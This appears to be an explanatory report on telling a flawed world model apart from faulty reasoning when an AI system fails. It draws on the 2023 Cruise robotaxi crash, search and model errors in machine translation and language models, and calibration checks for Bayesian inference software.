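# Telling a wrong world model from faulty reasoning when an AI system fails

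## Two ways to reach the same bad decision

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes a bad decision, the fault may lie in its model of the world or in how it reasoned from that model. A route planner with out-of-date traffic data can send a driver into a jam even if it searches the map flawlessly. Another planner with perfect data can send the driver into the same jam because it stops searching too early. Fresh data would fix only the first planner, but the driver may have no way of telling which one the car uses.

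Researchers who study human error also make this distinction. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) quotes Endsley, a cognitive engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, on why people fail at tasks. Endsley says they often make a choice that suits the situation they believe they are in, but they are wrong about the situation. In Endsley's view, checklists and procedures do not solve that part of the problem.

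### The San Francisco crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked late, struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

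Cruise (2024) commissioned a technical analysis from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and published it in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Exponent traced the car's second movement to a misclassified impact. When the taxi's software detects an impact, it works out where the car was hit from the positions of nearby objects just beforehand. The pedestrian was low down and close to the front bumper, so the car's body hid most of her from the lidars, the laser sensors used for this tracking. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. This led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drives to the edge of the road and parks, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

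The taxi's world model contained a second error. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for that kind of stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software looked for another place to stop. The taxi halted 8.8 seconds after the impact because the rotation of one rear wheel had drifted out of step with the others, triggering a fault mode. The software had still not recognised that a person was under the car.

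The taxi misclassified its collision and then carried out the manoeuvre its designers had prescribed for the collision it had recorded. A different taxi that correctly recorded a frontal impact would have dragged her in the same way if its designers had mistakenly paired frontal impacts with pulling over.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a single component, the Collision Detection Subsystem, both detects a collision and selects the response to it. Cruise updated that component but described the update only by its result, saying that with it the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. Engineers could have achieved this by improving the car's estimate of where a struck person is, or by making the car stay stopped after any collision with a person. Either change would give the same result in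 a replay of 2 October, but the car could behave differently under each when a cyclist actually hits its side. The official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), has a field for the cause of the defect, which is filled in as "NR", for "not reported". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) repeats Cruise's sentence about the stationary car and adds that Cruise had by then ceased operations. None of these documents shows whether Cruise changed the car's belief about where the person was or the rule that acted on that belief.

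### World model and inference

A world model is whatever a system uses to represent the current state of its surroundings and what would follow from each action, whether engineers wrote it out or it is implicit in a neural network. Many researchers use the term more narrowly. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, divided an agent into a large network that learned a compressed picture of its environment and how that environment changes, and a small controller that learned to act on the picture. A survey with the same main title, *World Models* (2026), reserves the term for an internal model that predicts how an environment evolves and how that depends on the agent's actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) sets a stricter test. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network first computes the robot's place on a floor plan, then computes the motor commands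 from that simplified state alone. Further conditions exclude states that are trivial by-products of the data or the task. The broad sense is the useful one for finding faults, because a system that fails the strict test can still act on a false assumption.

The state belief is the part of the world model that represents how things stand now. The side impact the taxi inferred and the mislabelled lane were both false state beliefs. The rest of the model represents how things change, and it can be wrong even when the state belief is correct. An earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* from Cruise describes software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. Such software may locate a bendy bus correctly but mispredict where its rear section will be a second later.

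Inference is everything that turns a world model and an aim into an answer or an action: deduction, probability calculation, search and planning. It also includes fixed rules, such as a table that pairs kinds of collision with responses, because engineers did that reasoning in advance and may have done it badly. The same drive contains a likely example of an inference failure from a few seconds earlier. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and for the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software had the predictions it needed to infer that possibility, but Exponent found that it checked only whether either would cross the taxi's path, not whether they might hit each other. The effect of this omission is less clear. Exponent judged that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman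 (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent reading of the same material by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that by Exponent's figures the taxi could still have avoided her by braking at the moment she landed in the lane.

These terms allow exact definitions of the two errors. World-model error is the loss that would remain if the system reasoned perfectly from the model it has. Inference error occurs when the system's answer or action departs from what its own model and aim support. Only world-model error is measured against the world, so an agent that reasons badly can still do well, and one that reasons flawlessly can still cause a disaster.

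Two other kinds of failure can look the same from outside. The first is an objective error, in which the system pursues the wrong aim even though its model and inference are sound. Software would make this error if it correctly registered a person under the car but drove on because its designers had given a clear lane more weight than her safety. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars, which had stalled and blocked traffic, may have pushed the designers to favour moving the car quickly after a crash. Recent schemes for classifying the failures of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps) also put wrong aims in a separate category. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), for instance, has one category for misreading what the user wants and another for faulty logic such as a missing prerequisite, and it allows a single failure to fall under both. The boundary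 between objective and world-model errors depends on how one describes the agent. If its aim is "do what the user wants", a misreading of the user is a false belief about the user, and so a world-model error.

The other look-alike is a slip, in which the agent selects one action and carries out another. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), a scheme for tracing failures in agents that work with images as well as text, annotators ask whether the agent chose the wrong target or chose the right one but acted on something else. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category called "action mismatch" for actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning. A slip can be ruled out for the taxi with some confidence, because the car pulled over as its software commanded, and Exponent found no evidence of failed sensors, actuators or computers, or of software faults, that could have contributed.

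### Splitting the cost

A simple identity divides the loss from a bad decision between the two errors. It involves three actions: the one the agent chose, the one that was really best, and the one that was best according to the agent's model. All costs are real costs, measured in the world:

cost(chosen) − cost(best) = [cost(best by the agent's model) − cost(best)] + [cost(chosen) − cost(best by the agent's model)]

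The first bracket, the model term, is the extra loss from following the agent's model perfectly instead of knowing the truth. The second bracket, the inference term, is the further loss from not taking the best action according to that model. The identity always holds because the loss from that best action is added in one bracket and subtracted in the other. When outcomes are uncertain, the losses are averages over possible outcomes, so a sensible gamble that turns out badly need not count as an error.

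Suppose an agent must choose among three routes and wants only to arrive soon.

| Route | True time (minutes) | Agent's estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 40 |
| C | 45 | 35 |

The agent takes B, which takes 30 minutes. The best route, A, takes 20, so the agent loses 10 minutes. By its own estimates it should have taken C, which actually takes 45 minutes. The model term is therefore 45 − 20 = 25 minutes, and the inference term is 30 − 45 = −15 minutes. The two terms always sum to the total loss, which here is 10 minutes.

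The model term can never be negative, because no route is really faster than the best one, but the inference term can. It compares the true travel times of the route the agent took and the route its model recommended, and the model's recommendation was based on false estimates. When the recommended route is bad, a reasoning error may lead the agent to a better one. Here, the agent failed to take the route its estimates favoured and saved a quarter of an hour as a result. The total loss cannot fall below zero, so a reasoning error can at most cancel the whole model term.

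To judge the quality of the reasoning, we measure the loss by the agent's own estimates. The agent estimated 40 minutes for B and 35 for C, so by those estimates it lost 5 minutes by choosing B. This loss is never negative, because C is by definition the route with the lowest estimate. The gap between 5 and −15 comes entirely from the agent's false estimates for the two routes. B really takes 10 minutes less than the agent estimated and C takes 10 more, and 5 − 10 − 10 = −15. The table below gives the result for each choice the agent could have made.

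| Route taken | Model term | Inference term | Total real loss | Loss by the agent's own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | −25 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 25 | −15 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

In this example, the worse the agent reasons, the sooner it arrives, as the last two columns show. Anyone who graded its reasoning by results would get the order backwards.

A false belief matters to the model term only if it changes which action comes out best. An agent that overestimated the travel time of all three routes by ten minutes would still choose the same route and lose no time. In the San Francisco case, for example, the taxi's software stopped and then resumed classifying the pedestrian as a pedestrian in the last moments before impact. But the collision rules treat every object that is not a vehicle as a person, so Exponent concluded that the unstable classification played no part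 in the pull-over.

The share of the loss attributed to each component also depends on which one engineers correct first. Suppose the agent's reasoning error is a habit of taking the second-fastest route on its list. If engineers corrected only its time estimates, it would still take B and lose 10 minutes, all now due to inference. If they corrected only the habit, it would take C and lose 25 minutes, which is worse than correcting nothing.

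For the taxi, the identity assigns all the harm of the dragging to either the model term or the inference term, depending on what a car should do when it has recorded a side impact with something it must treat as a person. Exponent identified the false record of a side impact as the root cause, which takes as given the designers' rule that the car should pull over after such an impact. Under that rule, pulling over was the best action according to the taxi's model, so all the harm belongs to the model term. Koopman rejects the rule. The system had recent information that a pedestrian had probably been hit and then lost to tracking, and Koopman judges that this should have required at least a remote operator's approval before the car moved again. If that is right, the taxi's own model already supported staying still. Staying still was also the best action in reality, so the model term is zero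 and all the harm comes from inference.

Koopman's reading is better supported. Exponent itself observed that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver can follow that policy without knowing where on the car the impact was. But Koopman also describes the taxi as behaving as if it had forgotten the pedestrian, and if the software had in fact lost its record of her, part of the fault lies with the world model. Even so, the rule of treating any unidentified object as a possible person applied throughout, and it may be enough to justify waiting. A firmer verdict would require the exact rules for choosing a response, and much of the passage on them is blacked out in the published analysis.

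### Repair and oversight

Working on the wrong component can waste effort or make things worse. A false state belief calls for better data or sensors, such as a corrected map or a way to detect a person beneath the car. Bad inference calls for a better rule, a deeper search or further training in how to use information the system already has. More computing power for planning would not have helped the taxi locate the pedestrian, and in the route example it would only make the agent surer of choosing C. Engineers who do not know which part failed may work on all of them at once. After an earlier investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard, NHTSA recorded improvements to "perception, prediction, and planning" together. That can reduce incidents without anyone learning what caused them. Some evidence from language models shows how a more precise diagnosis can help. *Reading Right, Acting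 Wrong* (2026) describes fast decision models that had read the decisive facts correctly but failed to combine them. Ordinary code that combined the models' own answers corrected the decision.

Oversight can likewise check either premises or steps. Checking steps means asking whether the action follows from the facts on record. This needs only the record and the rules, so a program can often do it, but a reviewer who accepted Cruise's rules would have passed the pull-over as correct. Checking premises means comparing the record with independent evidence about the world. Such evidence existed in the San Francisco crash. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and saw video of a pedestrian flung onto the bonnet, but by then the car was already moving. In a later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues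 that waiting for remote confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely. However, checking premises would not catch a planner that has the true time for every route and still takes B.

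## Machine translation: did the search fail, or the model?

Machine translation is a cleaner case than the San Francisco crash because engineers can examine the neural network and the search separately. In a typical system of the late 2010s, the network could score any translation, and a search procedure looked for one with a high score. Given a German sentence, the network estimated how likely each English word was to come first, then how likely each word was to follow those already chosen, up to a marker for the end of the sentence. The product of the estimates for a translation's words and end marker was the probability of the whole translation, which served as its score. Engineers usually add the logarithms of the estimates instead of multiplying, so scores are negative and the highest is the one nearest zero.

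No computer can score every possible translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe. Most systems therefore used beam search, which builds translations one word at a time and keeps only the few highest-scoring partial translations at each step. The number it keeps is called the beam width. Beam search can lose a good translation by dropping its opening words too early.

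*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes two causes of a bad translation: search errors, in which the search misses the highest-scoring output, and model errors, in which the network scores a worse translation above a better one. The survey warns that most mistakes are not necessarily search errors, even though beam search was much simpler than the search procedures of earlier systems.

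### The score-comparison test

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes the Optimization Verification test, which shows whether the search or the model caused a bad translation. The engineer has the network score both the system's output and a correct translation, which can come from a person. If the correct translation scores higher, the search failed, because it missed an output with a better score. Otherwise, the model's scoring is at fault.

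The German sentence "Es regnet in Strömen" means "It is pouring" but translates literally as "It rains in streams". The scores in this example are invented.

| Translation | Log-probability of each word, then of the end marker | Total |
|---|---|---|
| It rains in streams | −0.3, −0.6, −1.2, −0.9, −0.2 | −3.2 |
| It is pouring | −0.3, −0.9, −0.7, −0.1 | −2.0 |

With a beam width of one, the system outputs "It rains in streams". After "It", the word "rains" scores higher than "is", so the search drops "It is" and never reaches "pouring". The correct translation has a higher total score than this output, so this is a search error.

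Now suppose the system translates "Ich drücke dir die Daumen" as "I press your thumbs", with a score of −2.4. The correct translation, "I'll keep my fingers crossed for you", scores −5.1. This is a model error. Even a perfect search would not return the correct translation, because the literal one scores higher.

Ng recommends running the test on every mistake in a sample. If 95% of the mistakes come from the scoring and 5% from the search, perfecting the search would remove only about 5% of them. The comparison translation only has to be better than the system's output, not the best possible one.

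Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, extends the method to a self-flying helicopter. Engineers build a simulator of the helicopter and choose a cost function that penalises distance from the desired position. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, then practises in the simulator to find a controller with a low cost. Suppose the controller flies much worse than a human pilot:

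- If it flies well in the simulator but badly in the air, the simulator is wrong.
- If it also flies badly in the simulator, and the human's flying has a lower cost, the learning algorithm failed to find a good solution that existed.
- If it flies badly in the simulator and the human's flying has an equal or higher cost, the cost function is wrong.

These correspond to a world-model error, an inference error and an objective error. The translation test cannot distinguish a world-model error from an objective error, because a single score represents both what the network has learned about translation and what the system is trying to produce. The helicopter test stops at the first fault it finds, so when a controller flies badly in the simulator, the test can miss that the simulator is also inaccurate.

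The score comparison can also miss search errors, because it covers only two outputs and a third may score higher than both. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) used the comparison on systems that transcribe speech. It found search errors in at most 1% of cases and far more model errors, and concluded that the model was the main limitation. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that its count of search errors is incomplete, because the highest possible score was unknown.

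### What exact search revealed

Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to compute that highest score. Each added word lowers a translation's total, so a partial translation that already scores below some complete one can never end up scoring higher. Their program uses the score of the beam search output as its starting threshold. It then follows one partial translation at a time, abandons it once it falls below the threshold, and raises the threshold whenever it finds a better complete translation. In the invented example, the threshold starts at −3.2. Finding "It is pouring" raises it to −2.0, which rules out every translation that begins "It rains in", since those three words already total −2.1.

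This always finds the best output if it finishes, but it isn't guaranteed to finish quickly. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the most probable output is NP-hard for models that generate text in this way. A fast method that worked for all of them would also provide fast solutions to a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In practice, Stahlberg and Byrne's program finished on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English-to-German news test. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

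| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the best-scoring output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Ordinary beam search missed the network's highest-scoring output for more than half the sentences. Yet a search that always found that output made the translations far worse, because for 51.8% of sentences it was the empty string. For sentences longer than about 40 words, it was almost always empty. A larger, highly tuned network also gave the empty string the highest score for 25.8% of sentences.

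The weak search had been hiding a bad model. The invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network also gives a score of −1.6 to ending the translation before the first word. The table below shows what beam search then returns.

| Beam width | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It rains in streams | −3.2 |
| 2 | It is pouring | −2.0 |
| 3 | (empty) | −1.6 |

With a beam width of two, the search keeps "It is" but not the empty translation. With a width of three, it also keeps the empty translation, which scores higher than anything else by the third word. Ng's test gives the correct result at width one, that the search failed. But widening the beam, as Ng suggests, works at width two and does harm at width three. In the cost decomposition, the inference term had been negative.

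An engineer can guard against this with a substitution test, which means replacing one component with a version known to work and checking whether the failure disappears. Here the version known to work is exact search. Replacing beam search with it made the failure worse, which exposed a fault in the scoring that beam search had hidden.

The obvious patches only partly helped. When Stahlberg and Byrne banned translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the best-scoring outputs were still far too short. Another common patch divides each score by the length of the translation. On about half the test set, exact search with this patch reached a BLEU score of 36.4, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search without it. When they restricted exact search to the length of the human translation, it reached 37.9, so much of the damage came from how the scores treated length. Stahlberg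 and Byrne concluded that these systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors". *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that translation researchers still commonly use beam search with a narrow beam, and that quality falls beyond a certain width.

### The most probable translation as a target

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the wrong component and that the mistake is to look for the single most probable translation. Suppose a sentence has 1,000 good translations, each with a probability of 0.09%, and the empty string has a probability of 0.1%. If every other output is rarer still, the empty string is the most probable output, although good translations have 90% of the probability between them. On this view, the network's estimates may be sound, and the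 error is in the objective.

Eikema and Aziz examined the network without any search by drawing 1,000 random translations of each sentence according to the network's probabilities. An empty translation appeared at least once for between 7.2% and 29.1% of sentences held back from training, depending on the languages. In those cases, an average of only 1.2 of the 1,000 translations were empty. The random translations were also generally closer to human ones in length and word use than beam search outputs were.

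A perfectly trained network could have the same problem, because each good answer becomes less probable as the number of good answers grows. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) consider training data in which one of ten bad outputs occasionally replaces a good one. If a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, a good one remains the most probable output until a third of the examples are bad. If a scientific paper has 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely good abstracts, a bad output becomes the most probable once the share of bad examples exceeds about 8 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

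This explains the empty translations better than a failure to learn how long translations should be. But the network was still flawed, because it gave a good deal of probability to poor translations. On English-to-German news, single translations sampled at random from it scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, while those found by beam search scored 34.9.

Eikema and Aziz also tried a different rule for choosing a translation, called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Their system drew 30 random translations and chose the one most similar, on average, to the whole set. An empty translation does badly under this rule because it resembles none of the others. On test texts for Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, the method averaged 26.0 on METEOR, against 24.3 for beam search. For German it scored lower than beam search, at 34.4 against 37.1.

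The new target can also be flawed. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used the method with a language model built for translation and chose among its outputs with COMET, a neural network that rates translations. For English to Chinese, the average COMET rating rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. COMET's ratings also became inflated relative to human ones. An engineer who then used COMET to decide which translation was better in Ng's test would be relying on a metric that favors the system's output, because it was used to choose that output.

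### Search and model errors in large language models

Exact search has exposed the same fault in general-purpose language models. Yoshida and colleagues ran it on LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained further on instructions or conversations. Such models usually choose words partly at random instead of searching for the most probable response, so users seldom see the problem.

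Search can also go wrong when a separate network does the scoring. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), language models wrote several partial solutions to each problem, and a second network, the verifier, chose which to continue. With one final solution per problem, this beat drawing a solution at random. With 32, search with one type of verifier solved about 20 percentage points fewer competition problems than 32 independent random attempts did. In 77% to 89% of the failures with that verifier, the model had produced at least one promising partial solution, but the verifier had discarded every one. A problem counted as solved if any of its final solutions was right, so someone would still have to pick out the right one.

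Researchers disagree about whether to blame the model or the search when a language model reasons badly on its own. Developers often improve mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched, and sometimes exceeded, the gains from this training without changing the model. Its method, power sampling, favours whole responses that the model already rates as probable. This suggests that the original model's scores were good but the usual way of drawing responses didn't make full use of them.

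Later evidence limits that conclusion. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared probability with correctness on six benchmarks. Across different questions, answers with higher probability were often more likely to be right. But a search has to choose between answers to the same question, and among those there was no consistent relationship. Methods that produced more probable answers did not reliably produce more correct ones.

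In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations directly on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On an easier benchmark, power sampling raised accuracy by about two percentage points. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it did not consistently improve on taking the most probable word each time. They then let a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning choose the next word wherever its top choice differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time.

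| Method | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, original model's top choice where the two differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top choice where the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. Both methods begin with "Alright" and stop choosing at random at points of disagreement. Most of the remaining gain came only when the trained model supplied the words, so the original model's scores were at fault there. The evidence against power sampling is weaker, because power sampling left 22.4% of responses without a final answer, up from 12.2%, and a better sampler might recover more of the gain.

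But a fault in the scores can be a reasoning error rather than a world-model error. In a translation system, the search is a separate program. A reasoning model writes out its own steps, called a chain of thought, and its word scores determine both which step it tries next and which facts it states. In an example problem from Zhang and colleagues, the original model counted two families of solutions but overlooked their overlap, while the trained model checked for it. Under Ng's test, that mistake would count as a scoring fault, although it is a failure of reasoning.

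## Probabilistic programs: testing the calculation apart from the assumptions

A probabilistic program, unlike a language model, keeps its world model and its inference in separate pieces of code. The user writes assumptions about how some data arose, and a general-purpose algorithm computes what the data imply if those assumptions hold. The user can therefore test each part separately.

The assumptions are the program's world model. They consist of a prior, which gives the probability of each value of the unknown quantities before any data arrive, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data for each of those values. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each value given the data.

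For most models nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so Stan, a widely used system, returns a sample of values that should follow the posterior distribution. It uses a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from value to value and should spend time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. If the sample misses part of the posterior, Stan has made an inference error. Wrong assumptions are a world-model error, and they make even a perfect sample misleading.

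### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, described a way to test the algorithm alone:

1. Draw a value at random from the prior and call it the true value.
2. Simulate a dataset from the likelihood, using that value.
3. Run the algorithm on the simulated data to get a sample from the posterior.
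4. Count how many of the sampled values lie below the true one. This count is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

The first two steps produce data exactly as the program assumes, so the assumptions cannot be wrong for these data. If the algorithm is sound, every rank is equally likely. This follows from the two ways of writing the joint probability of a value θ and data y:

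p(θ) × p(y | θ) = p(y) × p(θ | y)

The left side describes the simulation, which draws a value and then the data. The right side describes drawing the data first and then a value from the posterior. Since the two are equal, the true value is a random draw from the correct posterior. When ranked among 999 other draws from that posterior, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks.

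Suppose the unknown is a mean whose prior is normal, centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The data are a single measurement with normal noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The correct posterior is normal, centred on half the measurement, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. A faulty algorithm finds the right centre but reports half the spread, about 0.35. If the true mean is 0.3 and the measurement is 1.4, both posteriors are centred on 0.7. About 290 of 999 draws from the correct posterior would fall below 0.3, but only about 130 of 999 from the faulty one would. Over many simulated datasets, the ranks of the true mean among the draws come out as follows.

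| Rank of the true value | Correct algorithm | Algorithm with half the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0–199 | 20% | 34% |
| 200–399 | 20% | 11% |
| 400–599 | 20% | 10% |
| 600–799 | 20% | 11% |
| 800–999 | 20% | 34% |

The faulty algorithm produces a U-shaped histogram because the true value lands too often at the edges of its narrow sample. Its 95% intervals contain the true value only 67% of the time. An algorithm whose spread is too wide produces a hump, and one whose values are too high produces too many low ranks.

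The repetition matters because a single hit or miss proves little. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a correct 95% interval still misses a random true value 5% of the time. A hit can also mislead, and Talts and colleagues give the example of code that mistakenly makes every spread ten times too wide. The true value would fall well inside its interval, and the code would look better than a correct version.

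Engineers who know how an algorithm is miscalibrated may be able to adjust its output without repairing the algorithm. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) extends the procedure to produce roughly calibrated intervals. In the normal example, doubling each draw's distance from the centre would be enough to correct the output.

The fault behind a bad histogram may lie in the algorithm, but it may also lie in the code that simulates the data or in the probabilistic program, if the two do not encode the same assumptions (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022, *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*). Talts and colleagues produced a U-shaped histogram by simulating data with a prior ten times as wide as the one in the program. The test therefore isolates the algorithm only if the engineer trusts both the simulation code and the program.

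A good histogram can mislead too. An algorithm that ignored the data and returned random values from the prior would pass, because the true values also come from the prior. Modrák and colleagues detect this failure by also ranking the values by how probable they make the data. The true value usually makes the data more probable than a random value from the prior does, so with this algorithm it would rank high too often.

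### The same assumptions, computed two ways

The eight-schools data, which the statistician Donald Rubin analysed in 1981, give the estimated effect of coaching on test scores in each school. In the usual model, the schools' true effects vary around a common average μ with a standard deviation τ, and each estimate equals the true effect plus noise. A programmer can write this model in two ways. In the centred form, the algorithm samples each school's effect directly. In the non-centred form, it samples a number z for each school from a standard normal distribution and computes the effect as μ + τz. Both forms encode the same assumptions, so they have the same correct posterior.

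When τ is small, all eight effects must lie close to μ, so in the centred form the plausible region narrows like a funnel. Steps that suit the wide part are too large for the narrow part, so the algorithm rarely enters it. In the non-centred form, the prior for z has the same width whatever τ is, which removes the narrow part when the data are weak. Talts and colleagues ran both forms in Stan. The centred form gave values of τ that were too large, which exaggerates how much the schools differ, while the non-centred form showed no bias. In this substitution test, changing only the method of calculation removed the failure, so the failure was an inference error.

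Which form works better depends on the data, however, and a test that averages over everything the prior allows can miss this. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) built a similar model with 50 groups and five observations in each. Both forms passed the ordinary test over 500 simulated datasets. The researchers then used a version of the test that focuses on the actual dataset. This version draws the true value from the posterior for that dataset, simulates a second dataset from that value, and runs the algorithm on both datasets together. If the algorithm is sound, the ranks should again be uniform.

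On a dataset with very different groups and little noise, the centred form was well calibrated but the non-centred form was not. On one with similar groups and a lot of noise, the centred form often overestimated τ and the non-centred form did much better. Stan's warnings indicated the same problems, but they did not show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

The ordinary test can also flag problems that do not matter for the data at hand. Säilynoja and colleagues fitted a predator–prey model to records of hare and lynx pelts from 1900 to 1920. The ordinary test indicated a problem because the broad priors allowed unrealistic populations that were hard to fit, but the version based on the actual records showed no problem.

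### Checking the assumptions

None of these tests can show whether the assumptions match the world, since all the new data come from the model. Posterior predictive checks compare the model with real data. The user fits the model to the real data, simulates new datasets from it, and compares them with the real one on some statistic, such as the largest value. If the real statistic is higher or lower than in nearly all the simulations, the model cannot reproduce that feature of the data.

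Suppose a factory counts the defects in each of 100 batches. The average is two, but 40 batches have none. An engineer models the counts with a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for independent random events. Under that model, about 14 of the 100 batches should have no defects, and there would rarely be more than 25. The factory had 40, so the Poisson assumption is wrong. A faster or more accurate inference algorithm would not help, but a model that allows for an extra group of flawless batches might.

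This conclusion depends on sound inference. An algorithm that wrongly put the average at four would also fail the check, even if the Poisson assumption were right. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) warns that a failed check does not distinguish bad inference from a model that cannot generate the data. It makes sense to test the algorithm first, and to blame the assumptions for a failed predictive check only if the algorithm passes.

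Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how well each check detects faulty programs. They made 200 test cases by introducing statistical errors into correct programs. The errors were of 14 kinds, most of them wrong assumptions, and all the test cases ran normally.

| Check used alone | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
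| Warnings from the sampling algorithm | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Predictions on held-out data, against a correct program | 59% | 0% |

Simulation-based calibration flagged faulty programs no more often than correct ones. Theory predicts this, because a program with wrong assumptions generates test data that fit those assumptions. The funnel-shaped centred model was one of the 14 errors, and the algorithm's warnings caught it. Xu and colleagues class it as a misspecified model, but its assumptions are correct, so in this report's terms it is an inference error.

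The last three checks together flagged 88% of the faulty programs. They did worst on programs that transformed a predictor wrongly, flagging only 26%, because such programs often still matched the statistics the checks used. Even when a check correctly flags a program, it may not identify which assumption is wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) presents a general method for detecting misspecification (wrong assumptions in the model) but leaves locating the faulty part to future work.

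Xu and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis helps with repair. They gave language models programs with statistical errors that were not visible in the code. The models fixed 46% of cases when given the results of the statistical checks, 36% when told only that the program might be misspecified, and 27% when told instead that it had passed ordinary software tests. The software tests were accurate, but they checked only whether the program ran and returned numbers of the right form. Being told that a faulty program had passed them discouraged the models from changing it.

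### Putting a bound on inference error

A rank histogram shows the direction of an error, while bidirectional Monte Carlo puts a bound on its overall size. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) introduced the method in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* to estimate the probability that a model gives to a dataset, averaged over the prior.

The forward run starts with a random value from the prior and gradually adds the influence of the data, adjusting the value and a running weight. The final weight equals the total probability on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of their average. The reverse run starts with a value from the posterior and gradually removes the influence of the data. It estimates one divided by the total probability, so the resulting estimate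 of the logarithm is too high on average. The correct figure very probably lies between the two estimates or close to them, and longer runs bring the estimates closer together.

The reverse run needs an exact posterior draw, which is usually unavailable for real data. For simulated data, the true value is such a draw, for the same reason that the ranks in simulation-based calibration are uniform.

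Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, showed that the average gap between the two estimates is also an upper bound on the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how far the algorithm's samples are from the correct posterior. In the normal example, halving the spread gives a divergence of 1.125, so an average gap of 0.2 would rule out an error that large.

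The strict guarantee holds only for simulated data and for algorithms that use this kind of gradual reweighting. To apply the method to a real dataset, the researchers fit the model to it, simulate data from the fitted settings, measure the gap on the simulated data, and check that the algorithm behaves similarly on the real data.

### When trouble in the calculation points to the model

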